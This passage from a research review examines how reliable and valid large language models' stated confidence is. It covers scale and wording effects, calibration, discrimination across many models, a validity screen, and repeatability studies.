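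Less familiar scales caused larger problems. When Dai and Wang raised the bottom of the scale to 60 and defined 60 as "no confidence", the models kept giving figures near 100, and GPT-5.2's M-ratio fell from 0.92 to 0.69. On a scale from 3 to 38, up to 21% of a model's replies fell clearly outside the permitted range. Even on a scale from 0 to 73, about 77% of GPT-5.2's figures were multiples of five. The models often seem to have answered as they would on the ordinary scale, even though the instructions gave the numbers a different meaning.

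These results show that the scale affects how useful a set of confidence figures is. The M-ratio summarises a whole set of questions, so it doesn't measure how far the confidence in a particular answer moves between scales. Two scales could have the same M-ratio even if the model gave high confidence to different questions on each. To measure parallel-forms reliability, a researcher would have to compare the figures from the two scales question by question.

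### Changing the words

Models can remain overconfident when a prompt is reworded, even when much else changes. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (May 2026), Karmakar and Chatterjee audited small open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They wrote each task in five ways, for example by paraphrasing it, reordering the instructions or adding worked examples. In a separate request, they asked for the model's confidence as a decimal between 0 and 1.

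Karmakar and Chatterjee's hardest test was MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions with ten options each. The five main models got 16% to 29% of the answers right. Their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 points higher than their accuracy, and 25 to 60 points higher than the probability they assigned to their chosen answer. When the researchers asked for a percentage instead of a decimal, all five models remained overconfident, and the results for four of them shifted by less than 10 points.

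This is good evidence that the overconfidence does not depend on one wording. It is much weaker evidence of parallel-forms reliability, because the average can stay the same while confidence on individual questions changes. If a new wording raised a model's confidence by 20 points on half of the questions and lowered it by 20 points on the other half, the average would not change.

The audit also found that, with one paraphrase of the tasks, Mistral-7B almost stopped giving usable confidence figures on three of the five benchmarks. On the film-review sentiment benchmark, only 0.2% of its replies contained a number that the software could find. With the other ordinary wordings, the rate ranged from 29% to 100%, depending on the benchmark. Because so many figures are missing under that paraphrase, a researcher who compared its average confidence with that of another wording would be comparing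 different sets of questions.

Another wording included an instruction to reason before answering. The grading software took the first character of each reply as the answer, so it marked replies that began with "Let" or "The" as wrong. The measured accuracy of Qwen-2.5-7B on a set of science questions fell from 90% to 10%, and returned to 90% when Karmakar and Chatterjee extracted the final answers properly. If the model had correctly stated 90% confidence throughout, the faulty grading would have made it look 80 percentage points overconfident.

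New wording can also change a model's answers. On the film reviews, Phi-4-mini's accuracy varied by 8 points across the four ordinary wordings, while a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's varied by 92 points. Comparing the DeepSeek model's confidence between wordings would therefore often mean comparing its confidence in two different answers.

*Calibration Is Not Enough*, which appeared in January 2026, tests methods of estimating confidence for three separate properties. Robustness requires confidence to stay the same when the prompt changes but its meaning doesn't. Stability requires it to stay the same when the answer is reworded, so "1869" and "in the year 1869" should receive equal confidence. Sensitivity requires it to change when the answer means something else, such as "1896". Methods that did well on calibration or discrimination often failed at least one of these tests.

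The results for robustness, stability and sensitivity each mean little without the other two. A model that always says 95% would be perfectly robust and stable, since neither a new prompt nor a reworded answer would change its confidence, but it would fail the sensitivity test because it would give 1896 the same confidence as 1869. A model that chose its confidence at random would appear sensitive, because its confidence would often differ between the two years, but it would fail the tests of robustness and stability.

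### Another occasion or another instrument?

A reworded prompt can be like a second occasion of measurement with the same instrument, as when someone weighs a bag of flour twice on the same kitchen scales. It can also be like a different instrument, such as a neighbour's scales, which may read 20 grams too high.

In classical test theory, two forms of a test are parallel only if each person has the same true score on both and the errors are equally large. The scales from 0 to 20 and from 60 to 100 clearly don't meet this standard, because confidence on one is much more informative than on the other. They are different instruments, so a low correlation between them would not mean that either is unreliable. Two polite versions of "How sure are you?" might well be parallel. A researcher can check by comparing their averages, spreads and agreement with outcomes.

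Whether a change of wording counts as measurement error also depends on how the stated confidence will be used. A company that has settled on one prompt can treat other wordings as different instruments and ignore them. Members of the public each phrase the question in their own way, so for them wording is another source of error, and it makes sense to treat each wording as another occasion of the same test.

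A comparison between wordings needs repeats of the identical prompt as a baseline. The forecasts that Yuan and colleagues collected show why. For each question, they had another model write its opposite, so that "Will the candidate win?" was paired with "Will the candidate fail to win?" The two probabilities should add up to 100%, but on single runs their sum missed 100% by about 22 points (the square root of an average squared error of 0.0468). Some of that gap could be variation between runs rather than an effect of the negative wording.

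When Yuan and colleagues averaged ten runs of each question, the squared error fell to 0.0112. If the runs were independent, variation between them accounts for about 85% of the single-run squared error, and averaging unlimited runs would leave a disagreement of only 8 or 9 points. The negative wording did have an effect, but comparing single runs would have made it look more than twice as large.

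The probabilities should also add up to 100% in sets of three or more outcomes that cover every possibility, but there averaging ten runs reduced the squared error by only 21%, from 0.224 to 0.176. By the same calculation, about three quarters of the error was systematic, and the totals would still have missed 100% by about 41 points without any noise. Single runs could not have shown that the errors were mostly random in the pairs and mostly systematic in the larger sets. The same limit applies to rewordings of one question, although the questions compared here were related and not reworded.

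The same problem affects correlations, including the 0.126 cited earlier between two confidence formats in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*. If each format had a test-retest reliability of 0.90, noise would have lowered the correlation very little. The correlation between the stable parts of the two ratings would be 0.14, so the formats would be measuring almost unrelated things. If each had a reliability of only 0.20, the stable parts would have a correlation of 0.63, and noise would be the main reason the observed correlation was so low.

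A study that runs each wording once at a temperature of 0 still needs a baseline. The earlier model assigned a probability of 55% to "90" and 45% to "70". If another wording reversed these probabilities, the model's stated confidence would fall by 20 points at a temperature of 0, but its average at a temperature of 1 would fall by only 2 points, from 81% to 79%. Single figures at a temperature of 1 would often differ by 20 points even when the wording stayed the same.

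## Whether stated confidence agrees with outcomes

Kadavath and colleagues (2022) showed in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that models could sometimes tell which questions they had answered correctly. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in words. Tian and colleagues (2023) reported in *Just Ask for Calibration* that models trained on human feedback could state confidence that was better calibrated than the probabilities they assigned to their answers. Xiong and colleagues (2024) found widespread overconfidence, with most stated figures between 80% and 100%. Models are still overconfident on average, but some of the many that now reason at length before answering are much better calibrated. Researchers have also begun to ask whether the stated figure is an estimate of correctness at all.

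### Calibration on easy and hard questions

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence in their preferred answers and got 79% right. That nine-point gap depends heavily on the mix of questions. The models tended to be overconfident on logic problems from a law school entrance test, where they averaged 58.6% correct. Nearly all were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, where they did well.

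Such question sets differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, a test that keeps the type of question the same. The model receives a person's sex and minimum age and guesses the age at which that person will die. It then states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the real probability for any guess, so the comparison avoids the chance variation that comes from scoring each answer as right or wrong.

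The table shows seven of the 11 models. The last column gives how many points overconfidence rose for each point of added question difficulty. A model that stated the same confidence at every level of difficulty would have a value of about 1.

| Model | Average confidence | Average real probability | ECE | Rise in overconfidence with difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.4% | 53.8% | 0.025 | 0.09 |
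| o3 | 54.1% | 54.2% | 0.029 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.2% | 54.4% | 0.031 | 0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.8% | 54.0% | 0.063 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o | 59.8% | 54.5% | 0.085 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72.0% | 53.5% | 0.185 | 0.87 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 79.8% | 53.0% | 0.267 | 1.00 |

These models guessed ages about equally well, so the large differences in calibration did not come from differences in accuracy. The five models marketed as reasoning models had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the six chat models. Their stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the real probability, compared with 0.48 for the chat models.

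When a guess had to be within one year of the correct answer, the models stated an average confidence of 34.2%, but the actual probability of being correct was 9.6%. When it could be up to 20 years off, they stated 80.5%, and the actual probability was 92.0%. Psychologists call this pattern in people the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues attribute it to confidence being a noisy signal of accuracy.

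Random error alone is unlikely to explain it here. Michael and colleagues grouped the questions by their real difficulty, and errors that average zero would not change each group's average confidence, except where the ends of the scale limit them. A value near 1 in the last column, like Claude Haiku 3's, suggests systematic error.

LifeEval covers only one kind of question, and the models' training data may have included the life tables. That could improve a model's calibration on this test without improving it elsewhere.

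### Discrimination in 33 models

*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) measured discrimination, but not calibration, in newer models. In March and April 2026, 33 models answered up to 1,500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The models answered each question in a separate conversation and stated their confidence from 0 to 100.

| Model | AUROC |
|---|---|
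| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.806 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 0.793 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.792 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.769 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.765 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.712 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.649 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.565 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.498 |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score of the 33 models. In about four out of five pairs of one right and one wrong answer, it stated higher confidence in the right one. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best calibrated model on LifeEval but ranked only near the middle of the atlas. The two tests used different questions and different measures, so the difference in rank doesn't prove that its calibration is better than its discrimination, but neither result would have predicted the other.

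Confidence was most informative on applied professional subjects such as law and medicine, with an average AUROC of 0.750, and least informative on formal reasoning (0.655) and natural science (0.662). This ordering holds for the models as a group. Cacioli found the pattern for any single model too unstable to use, because the good models made very few mistakes in each subject area.

AUROC can improve because a model becomes less confident in its wrong answers or because it corrects answers that an older model got confidently wrong. Cacioli separated these two effects by following the questions that the older model had answered wrongly with at least 70% confidence. Between Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, AUROC rose from 0.708 to 0.798. The newer model still got 65% of those questions wrong, but its confidence in the wrong answers was 7.9 points lower on average. Between Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B,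 AUROC rose more, from 0.565 to 0.771, mainly because the newer model got 83% of the questions right. On questions that only the newer Gemma model got wrong, its confidence averaged 90.8%, which would have given users little warning of those errors.

The atlas also contains one retest, in which GLM-5 answered the same 598 questions three months later with the same prompt and settings. For 98.5% of the questions, its answers were either right in both runs or wrong in both, and its stated confidence had a correlation of 0.71 between runs. The AUROC rose from 0.697 to 0.759. Both runs contained few mistakes, so a difference of that size between two models would also mean little.

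### Steady figures that carry no information

Gemma 3 1B stated a confidence of exactly 100 on 96% of the atlas questions. Two runs would therefore match at least 92% of the time (0.96 × 0.96) even if its stated confidence were unrelated to the questions. Its AUROC is 0.498, with a confidence interval from 0.487 to 0.508, so a small sample does not explain why its confidence fails to separate right answers from wrong ones.

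An older model, Qwen1.5-7B-chat, came close to the same extreme. *Screen Before You Interpret* (Cacioli, 2026) reanalysed data that Yang and colleagues released in 2024 and found that, across ten benchmarks, the standard deviation of the model's confidence within a benchmark averaged only 1.1 points. Its average AUROC was 0.501. Shuffling its confidence figures among the questions would typically change them by less than 2 points, so a retest that reported only the average difference would give this model an excellent result.

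Such crowding was common among the small models tested in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026). Seven models answered 524 trivia questions each. They came from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families, and included a small Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. On average, the models stated at least 95% confidence in 91.7% of their answers. Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B never stated confidence below 50%.

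Results were worse when the models stated their confidence on the ten-phrase scale described earlier instead of as a percentage. The models were told to classify their confidence without any explanation, and accuracy on the trivia questions fell below 5% for five of the seven. That particular prompt may have caused the drop, since one Llama model's accuracy was still 65% among the replies that the software could read.

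A confidence figure that is the same for almost all inputs can still be useful, because the few lower figures may fall on wrong answers. Cacioli's conclusion that a system could not act on a figure that is the same for 97% of its inputs is therefore too strong as a general rule. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly and states 100% confidence for all its right answers and for 70% of its wrong ones. It would state 100% on 91% of the questions, and its AUROC would be only 0.65. But a user who checked the other 9% would find 30% of the mistakes without checking any right answers.

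The seven models had AUROCs from 0.527 to 0.683, so for most of them, stated confidence helped slightly in telling correct answers from wrong ones. By contrast, the rare lower figures from Gemma 3 1B did not help with this. Cacioli also averaged the seven models' figures for each question and found a correlation of 0.50 between that average and the question's difficulty.

### A screen for usable confidence

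Psychologists often check personality questionnaires for careless or one-sided answering before they interpret the scores. Someone who answers "true" to every item gets a score that doesn't describe their personality. Cacioli proposed a similar check for language models, using the keep-or-withdraw and betting choices from the Metacognitive Monitoring Battery, described earlier.

Cacioli (2026) first applied the check to the battery's 20 models in *Before You Interpret the Profile* and judged four uninterpretable. In the other 16, the decision to keep an answer correlated with the answer being right at 0.18 on average. Cacioli has since withdrawn these figures and replaced them in the corrected version of *Screen Before You Interpret*.

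The worst errors came from a set of 72 free-text questions. DeepSeek-R1 declined to answer 71 of them, but the software recorded each refusal as an answer that the model had kept and bet on, and then marked it wrong. R1 therefore appeared to keep its wrong answers and withdraw its right ones, with a correlation of −0.80. The software also graded these questions by matching text. Of the 168 answers it marked wrong across all the models, 83 were right but used different notation. (The results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 described earlier came from other parts of the same battery.)

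The atlas had a similar problem. Its software recorded a confidence of 50 whenever it could not find a figure in a reply, which happened in 980 of GPT-oss-120B's 1,500 replies. The model's AUROC was 0.530 with those 50s included and 0.800 without them. A researcher who repeated the test with the same software would have seen the same 50s and might have counted them as evidence of reliability.

The corrected screen leaves out the free-text questions and uses the remaining 452, which have two options each. It checks whether a model keeps at least 95% of its wrong answers, withdraws at least half of its right answers, or withdraws right answers more often than wrong ones. A model passes only if it withdraws wrong answers significantly more often than right ones.

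| Verdict | Models | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid | DeepSeek-R1 | Withdrew 95% of its right answers |
| Indeterminate | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking | Kept 96% of their wrong answers, but made only 24 and 27 mistakes |
| Indeterminate | Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 nano | No detectable link between withdrawing an answer and its being wrong |
| Valid | The other 15 | Correlations between keeping an answer and its being right of 0.10 to 0.32 |

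"Valid" here means only that the decisions carry some information. GLM-5 had the highest correlation of the 20 models but kept 16 of its 20 wrong answers.

Cacioli is the sole author of all four papers, and no independent team has yet checked the screen on new data. He asked each question in the battery once. He settled several of the screen's rules after seeing the data he applied them to, so he presents the verdicts as descriptions of these models and not as a test of the method. When he drew random halves of the questions, only six of the 20 models received the same verdict at least 90% of the time. The number of mistakes is the main limit. A model that kept every wrong answer would still have to make at least 35 mistakes before the screen could call it Invalid for that reason, and half of the models made fewer.

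Applying the screen to percentages requires a cutoff between high and low confidence, and the result depends on the cutoff chosen. In the atlas data, 24 of the 33 models were Invalid with a cutoff of 50, because they almost never stated confidence that low. With a cutoff between 90 and 95, 28 or 29 of the 33 were Valid. The saturation study used 50, so its finding that all seven small models were Invalid reflects that cutoff more than whether their highest figures were informative. The study also cited evidence that Invalid models had much lower AUROCs, but Cacioli now regards that comparison as close to circular, since both measures came from the same decisions.

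A model that passes in one format won't necessarily pass in another either. DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking did badly with keep-or-withdraw decisions but had AUROCs of about 0.75 to 0.77 when they stated percentages on MMLU. Three Gemma 3 models did well with keep-or-withdraw decisions but badly with percentages. Across the 20 models, performance on the two tests was unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.07. The tests differed in both questions and format, so the comparison can't show which difference was responsible.

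### Correctness or commitment

If stated confidence predicts correctness only modestly, it may measure something else. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, argues that it mainly reflects how ready a model is to stand by its answer.

He tested this in two stages. A model first answered a question and, in a separate step, rated its confidence, without being told that a decision would follow. It then saw its answer again and chose either to commit, which would show the answer to a fictitious user, or to abstain, which would show the user "I don't know". Kumaran could calculate two AUROCs from the same confidence ratings, one for predicting whether the answer was right and one for predicting whether the model would commit to it.

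The comparison used two sets of multiple-choice questions and four models that did not reason before answering: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B. For confidence stated as one of ten phrases, the AUROC for commitment was higher than the AUROC for correctness in all eight combinations of model and question set, by 0.05 to 0.26 (median 0.13). For calibrated token probabilities, which come from the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options, the median difference was only about 0.02.

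A gap of this kind can arise even when confidence exactly matches the probability of being correct and carries no other information. The first invented model in this report states 90% on easy questions and 60% on hard ones, and is right exactly that often. Its AUROC for correctness is 0.70, because chance determines which hard questions it gets right. If it commits to every easy answer and abstains on every hard one, its AUROC for commitment is 1. The gap of 0.30 is larger than any that Kumaran found.

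To address this problem, Kumaran removed from stated confidence everything that the calibrated token probabilities could account for. What remained still predicted whether the model would commit, but it predicted correctness little better than chance. This is stronger evidence than the gap itself, because any leftover information about correctness should have predicted correctness. Kumaran reports the same dissociation in four reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-oss-120B. In Gemma 4, he shifted later decisions to abstain by adding a pattern linked to stated confidence to the model's internal activity.

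The leftover part could still be a mistaken judgement about correctness that affects both the confidence figure and the decision, rather than a separate tendency to commit. Either would affect someone using the figure in much the same way. The model produced its confidence and its decision in separate steps, so whatever they share probably persists from one request to the next. In a repeat test, this shared part would be included in the stable score and would raise reliability without raising validity.

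*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran et al.) gives evidence that models' decisions to abstain depend on confidence. The researchers strengthened or weakened a pattern of internal activity associated with high confidence in Gemma 3 27B. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when they weakened the pattern most, and on 7.0% when they strengthened it most. They derived the pattern from token probabilities, so the experiment doesn't establish that stated confidence has the same effect. Stated confidence did help to predict abstention in all four models they analysed, even after they accounted for token probabilities, but it was worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones.

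These findings are consistent, because a signal can guide a model's decisions without being very accurate. When GPT-4o had to answer 1,000 multiple-choice questions, it got 637 right and 363 wrong. When it could abstain and was falsely warned that some questions had no correct answer, it got 300 right and 134 wrong. It gave 229 fewer wrong answers but also 337 fewer right ones, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%.

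### Stated confidence against token probabilities

Researchers disagree about whether stated confidence or token probability better predicts correctness, and much of the disagreement comes from how they compare the two. Kumaran found that token probabilities predicted correctness better, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for confidence stated using the ten phrases and 0.51 to 0.68 for confidence stated from 0 to 100. Michael and colleagues found that the two measures were similarly calibrated in GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models, though stated confidence was slightly better in many cases. Both studies tested GPT-4o, so differences between models cannot fully explain the conflicting results.

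One difference between the studies is whether the model reasons before answering. Kumaran's four models chose an option immediately, so their token probabilities reflected how strongly they favoured it over the others. Michael and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning on most of their question sets. Once a model has written "therefore the answer should be C", the letter C is almost certain to come next, however weak the reasoning was, so the token probability mainly shows that the model is following its own text. Michael and colleagues point out this flaw and report the comparison only because they had planned it in advance.

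Results also depend on whether the raw probabilities are rescaled. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* used temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant to bring its probabilities closer to its accuracy on a separate set of questions. For GPT-4o, the constant was 4.1, which would turn a probability of 99% on a two-option question into about 75%. A researcher who skipped this step would find GPT-4o's token probabilities badly overconfident. Scaling doesn't change the AUROC on two-option questions, but with more options it can change how questions rank by confidence, and therefore the AUROC.

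Grouping the data can also change the result. *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (2024) found only a weak correlation between probabilistic and verbalized confidence across individual answers. In most cases, the correlation was much higher when the researchers grouped the answers into ten bins. Averaging over bins hides disagreement on individual answers, so the binned result is less useful to someone deciding whether to trust a particular answer.

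Finally, which confidence signal performs best can depend on whether researchers measure calibration or discrimination. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* compared stated confidence with a measure of consensus in the model's behaviour and a signal from its internal activity. Their ECEs were 0.036, 0.043 and 0.037, too close to rank. But the consensus measure had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence, so it separated likely right answers from likely wrong ones much better. The figures for each signal come from somewhat different questions, so the size of this advantage is uncertain.

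## Studies that test repeatability and accuracy on the same questions

Few studies measure both how much a model's stated confidence varies and how well it matches outcomes on the same questions. Most of these studies reword the confidence question, repeat the answer, or ask the model to rate its general ability, rather than repeating the identical confidence question. Each method shows something different about the stated confidence that a user sees.

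### Fixed answers, new wording

Meyer and colleagues drew 100 questions from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with lists of accepted answers, and later dropped one. DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 answered each question and stated their confidence in the same reply. In a separate request, the researchers showed each model its own answer and asked how likely it was to be right. They then repeated this request in two other forms, one using a scale from 0 to 100 and the other asking for the probability that the answer was *wrong*, which they subtracted from one.

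| Model and new wording | Average change | Changed by at least 20 points | Crossed an 80% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 0 to 100 | 8.4 points | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| DeepSeek, probability of being wrong | 4.3 points | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Sonnet, 0 to 100 | 5.3 points | 6.1% | 4.0% |
| Sonnet, probability of being wrong | 6.6 points | 7.1% | 6.1% |

A user who checks every answer with a stated confidence below 80% would have checked or skipped nine of DeepSeek's 99 answers depending on the wording, and DeepSeek got only nine answers wrong in total.

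The same confidence figures still separated right answers from wrong ones very well. Before the rewording, their AUROC was 0.920 for DeepSeek and 0.959 for Sonnet. The 0 to 100 version raised DeepSeek's to 0.944, while the two new versions lowered Sonnet's to 0.927 and 0.909. (The AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937 cited earlier are for the confidence that the models stated along with their answers, and Meyer and colleagues did not reword the request for it.) Rewording can change decisions while discrimination stays good, because a figure can cross the 80% threshold without changing much in rank. DeepSeek's confidence in its finished answers averaged 77.6%, so many of its figures may have been close to that threshold.

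These results measure parallel-forms reliability, because Meyer and colleagues never repeated an identical confidence question. DeepSeek judged its answers at a temperature of 0, so sampling should not have caused any of its changes, but some of Sonnet's changes could be ordinary variation between runs.

*Look It Up* (2025) reports a similar check on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet, using 100 questions and two wordings of the confidence request. Stated confidence under the two wordings correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. The paper treats this as reassuring, but a correlation would not show whether one wording produced higher confidence overall.

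The small number of mistakes in the trivia study limits what it can show about accuracy. Sonnet made eight, so each wrong answer determines an eighth of its AUROC. The fall from 0.959 to 0.909 could have come from a single wrong answer whose stated confidence rose past that of 40% of the right answers.

### Checking the answer key

Meyer and colleagues first graded the answers with software that compared them with TriviaQA's accepted answers. They then read every answer the software had marked wrong and found that four of DeepSeek's and three of Sonnet's were right. For example, the software had rejected "Hazell" because the key said "James Hazell". In another case the key itself was wrong, crediting the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles instead of eight. They dropped one question, which asked about the disputed origin of French fries.

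| | DeepSeek | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Marked wrong by the software | 14 | 12 |
| Actually right | 4 | 3 |
| Dropped as disputed | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong after the audit | 9 | 8 |
| Accuracy before and after | 86% and 90.9% | 88% and 91.9% |

Grading errors can look like overconfidence, and they also lower measured discrimination. Suppose the models were as confident in the misgraded answers as they typically were in their right answers. With the disputed question left out, the uncorrected key's four mistakes in a hundred would then have lowered the AUROC from an excellent 0.956 and 0.937 to a fairly good 0.82 or so for both models.

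Automatic grading did even worse on longer text. DeepSeek wrote 100 claims for short biographies, and Sonnet checked them against Wikipedia without being given DeepSeek's confidence. Sonnet labeled 20 claims as contradicted by the evidence, but the researchers changed 15 of those labels after reading the claims. DeepSeek's confidence was high even on the five claims that remained contradicted, averaging 83.0%, compared with 91.9% on the supported claims.

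Both audits checked only answers or claims that the first grader had counted against the model, so they would have missed any wrong answer that the software accepted. Such errors are probably rare when the software matches answers against a list, but an audit of this kind can only make a model look more accurate.

### Answer agreement as a rival measure

If a model's stated confidence shifts when the question changes, a researcher might prefer to count how often the model repeats its answer. In the trivia study, this agreement measure did worse than stated confidence, with AUROCs of 0.765 for DeepSeek and 0.790 for Sonnet. Repeated errors explain most of DeepSeek's shortfall. DeepSeek gave nine wrong answers, and all three extra samples repeated four of them. Right answers could at best tie with those four, so the highest AUROC that agreement could have reached was (5 + 4 × 0.5) ÷ 9, or 0.78.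 For Sonnet, all three extra samples repeated two of eight wrong answers, so the maximum was 0.875.

Taking more than three samples would help with mistakes that the model makes on most runs, because three samples can easily agree by chance, but it would not help with a mistake that the model makes every time. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 94 multiple-choice cases from the quizzes of the Korean Society of Ultrasound in Medicine. Each case had medical images, a short description of the patient and five possible diagnoses. Each model answered every case 20 times at a temperature of 1 and stated a confidence percentage each time.

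Han and colleagues measured repeatability with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when all the answers to each case agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict. Kappa was between 0.73 and 0.80 for all four models. GPT-4o was slightly more consistent than GPT-5 (0.77 to 0.79, compared with 0.73 to 0.75), but its first answer was right in only 44% of cases, compared with 67% for GPT-5.

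Kappa measures how consistent the answers were. The researchers also had 20 confidence figures for every case, enough to calculate an intraclass correlation, but they report only how well those figures predicted correctness. The next table gives the AUROC and then the ECE.

| Model | First stated confidence | Mean stated confidence | Answer agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.532, 0.208 | 0.661, 0.216 | 0.790, 0.168 |
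| GPT-5 | 0.719, 0.176 | 0.659, 0.172 | 0.740, 0.206 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.706, 0.340 | 0.636, 0.284 | 0.668, 0.304 |
| GPT-4o | 0.597, 0.468 | 0.592, 0.436 | 0.577, 0.413 |

Answer agreement was clearly better than the first stated confidence only for Gemini. The confidence intervals for the AUROCs extend about 0.1 either way, so most of the other differences could be due to chance. For GPT-4o, none of the three measures was detectably better than guessing.

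Averaging lowered the AUROC for GPT-5 and Claude, even though it reduces random error. Han and colleagues suspect that the first figures did well partly by luck, and that averaging made the figures for different cases more alike. Another possible reason is that the two columns are based on different answers. The first confidence is scored against the answer from the first run, while the mean covers only the runs that gave the most common answer and is scored against that answer. For example, a model might answer B with 85% confidence on 14 runs and other options with 60% confidence on six. If the first run is one of those six, its 60% is a useful warning, but the mean for B is still 85%. Some of the variation between runs was informative, as in the earlier example of changing answers.

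Averaging also changed the Brier scores only slightly. GPT-4o's improved from 0.459 to 0.436 and Claude's from 0.339 to 0.317, so most of the error in these two models' confidence was systematic. The other two models' scores became slightly worse. A model that stated 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

Han and colleagues got their best results by combining the two signals. For each option, they multiplied the share of runs that chose it by the average confidence in those runs, so an option chosen in 12 of 20 runs with 80% average confidence scores 48%. The AUROC of this score was 0.826 for Gemini and 0.767 for GPT-5, and its ECE was lower than that of stated confidence for all four models. Some of the improvement in calibration may occur simply because these models were overconfident and the calculation always lowers confidence when runs disagree. Han and colleagues also devised the score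 after seeing the data, so it needs to be tested on new cases. In the trivia study, averaging stated confidence and agreement raised DeepSeek's AUROC and lowered Sonnet's, but neither change was statistically reliable.

Other medical studies disagree about whether a model's repeatable answers are more likely to be correct. In *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, agreement between repeated diagnoses was the best available sign of a correct one. Its AUROC was 0.860 over 551 cases, compared with 0.747 for the probability that the model assigned to its own output. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* measured the similarity of ChatGPT-4's whole outputs on cases from the US medical licensing exam. With four of five prompts, outputs were no more repeatable on cases the model diagnosed correctly than on those it got wrong.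 The results may differ partly because the first study compared diagnoses and the second compared whole outputs, which can be worded differently but reach the same diagnosis.

### A questionnaire about ability

In *Simulated Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Jackson, Jensen and colleagues (2025) gave ten models the General Self-Efficacy Scale, a questionnaire psychologists use to measure people's belief in their ability to cope. They repeated an identical prompt, but it did not ask about any particular answer. Respondents rate ten statements, such as "I can usually find several solutions" to a problem, from 1 (not at all true) to 4 (exactly true), for a total between 10 and 40.

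This kind of general self-rating differs from stated confidence because nothing can prove it right or wrong. A rating of 3 for coping with problems doesn't correspond to any particular frequency of right answers, so calibration doesn't apply to it. It also can't help a user decide which answers to check, because it is the same for all of them. Researchers can only test whether models with higher ratings perform better. Some studies use a measure between general self-ratings and stated confidence. In *Assessing the Accuracy and Reliability of Large Language Models in Psychiatry*, models were shown a question and rated how likely they were to get it right before answering it. That rating refers to a particular question, but not to a particular answer.

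Jackson and colleagues gave models the questionnaire in four conditions: with no task beforehand, and after three maths questions, three common-sense questions or three texts to summarise. They ran each condition three times. In 380 of the 400 combinations of model, condition and statement, the model gave the same rating on all three runs. Changing the order of the statements altered only one of 40 total scores.

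They also report intraclass correlations of 0.91 to 0.93 for the test of item order, but these are less informative than they look. The calculation treats each model's 30 ratings as repetitions of one measurement, although they cover ten different statements. It also gives the reliability of the average of those ratings. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a single rating would have a reliability of only about 0.25 to 0.32. The count of unchanged scores is better evidence of stability.

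The high stability disappeared for some models when the preceding task changed. These are the total scores of four of them.

| Model | No task | After maths | After common sense | After summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 31 | 31 | 31 | 31 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Qwen3-30B | 10 | 30 | 26 | 27 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29 | 19 | 31 | 17 |

All ten models answered every maths and common-sense question correctly, so differences in their self-ratings can't have reflected differences in performance on these tasks. Qwen3-4B rated itself 12 points lower after the maths questions than after the common-sense questions, and Grok 4 rated itself 13 points higher than Gemini in both conditions.

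That is weaker evidence against self-ratings than it seems. When every model scores 100%, no self-rating can predict which one does better. The models could differ only on the three summaries, and most of the mistakes there came from a single medical note. The questionnaire also suits models badly because its questions are about effort and staying calm, and the models with the lowest scores on it often explained that such ideas did not apply to them. Asking "Are you sure?" could also lower the score. Gemma 3 27B's score fell from 21 to 10 after three such questions.

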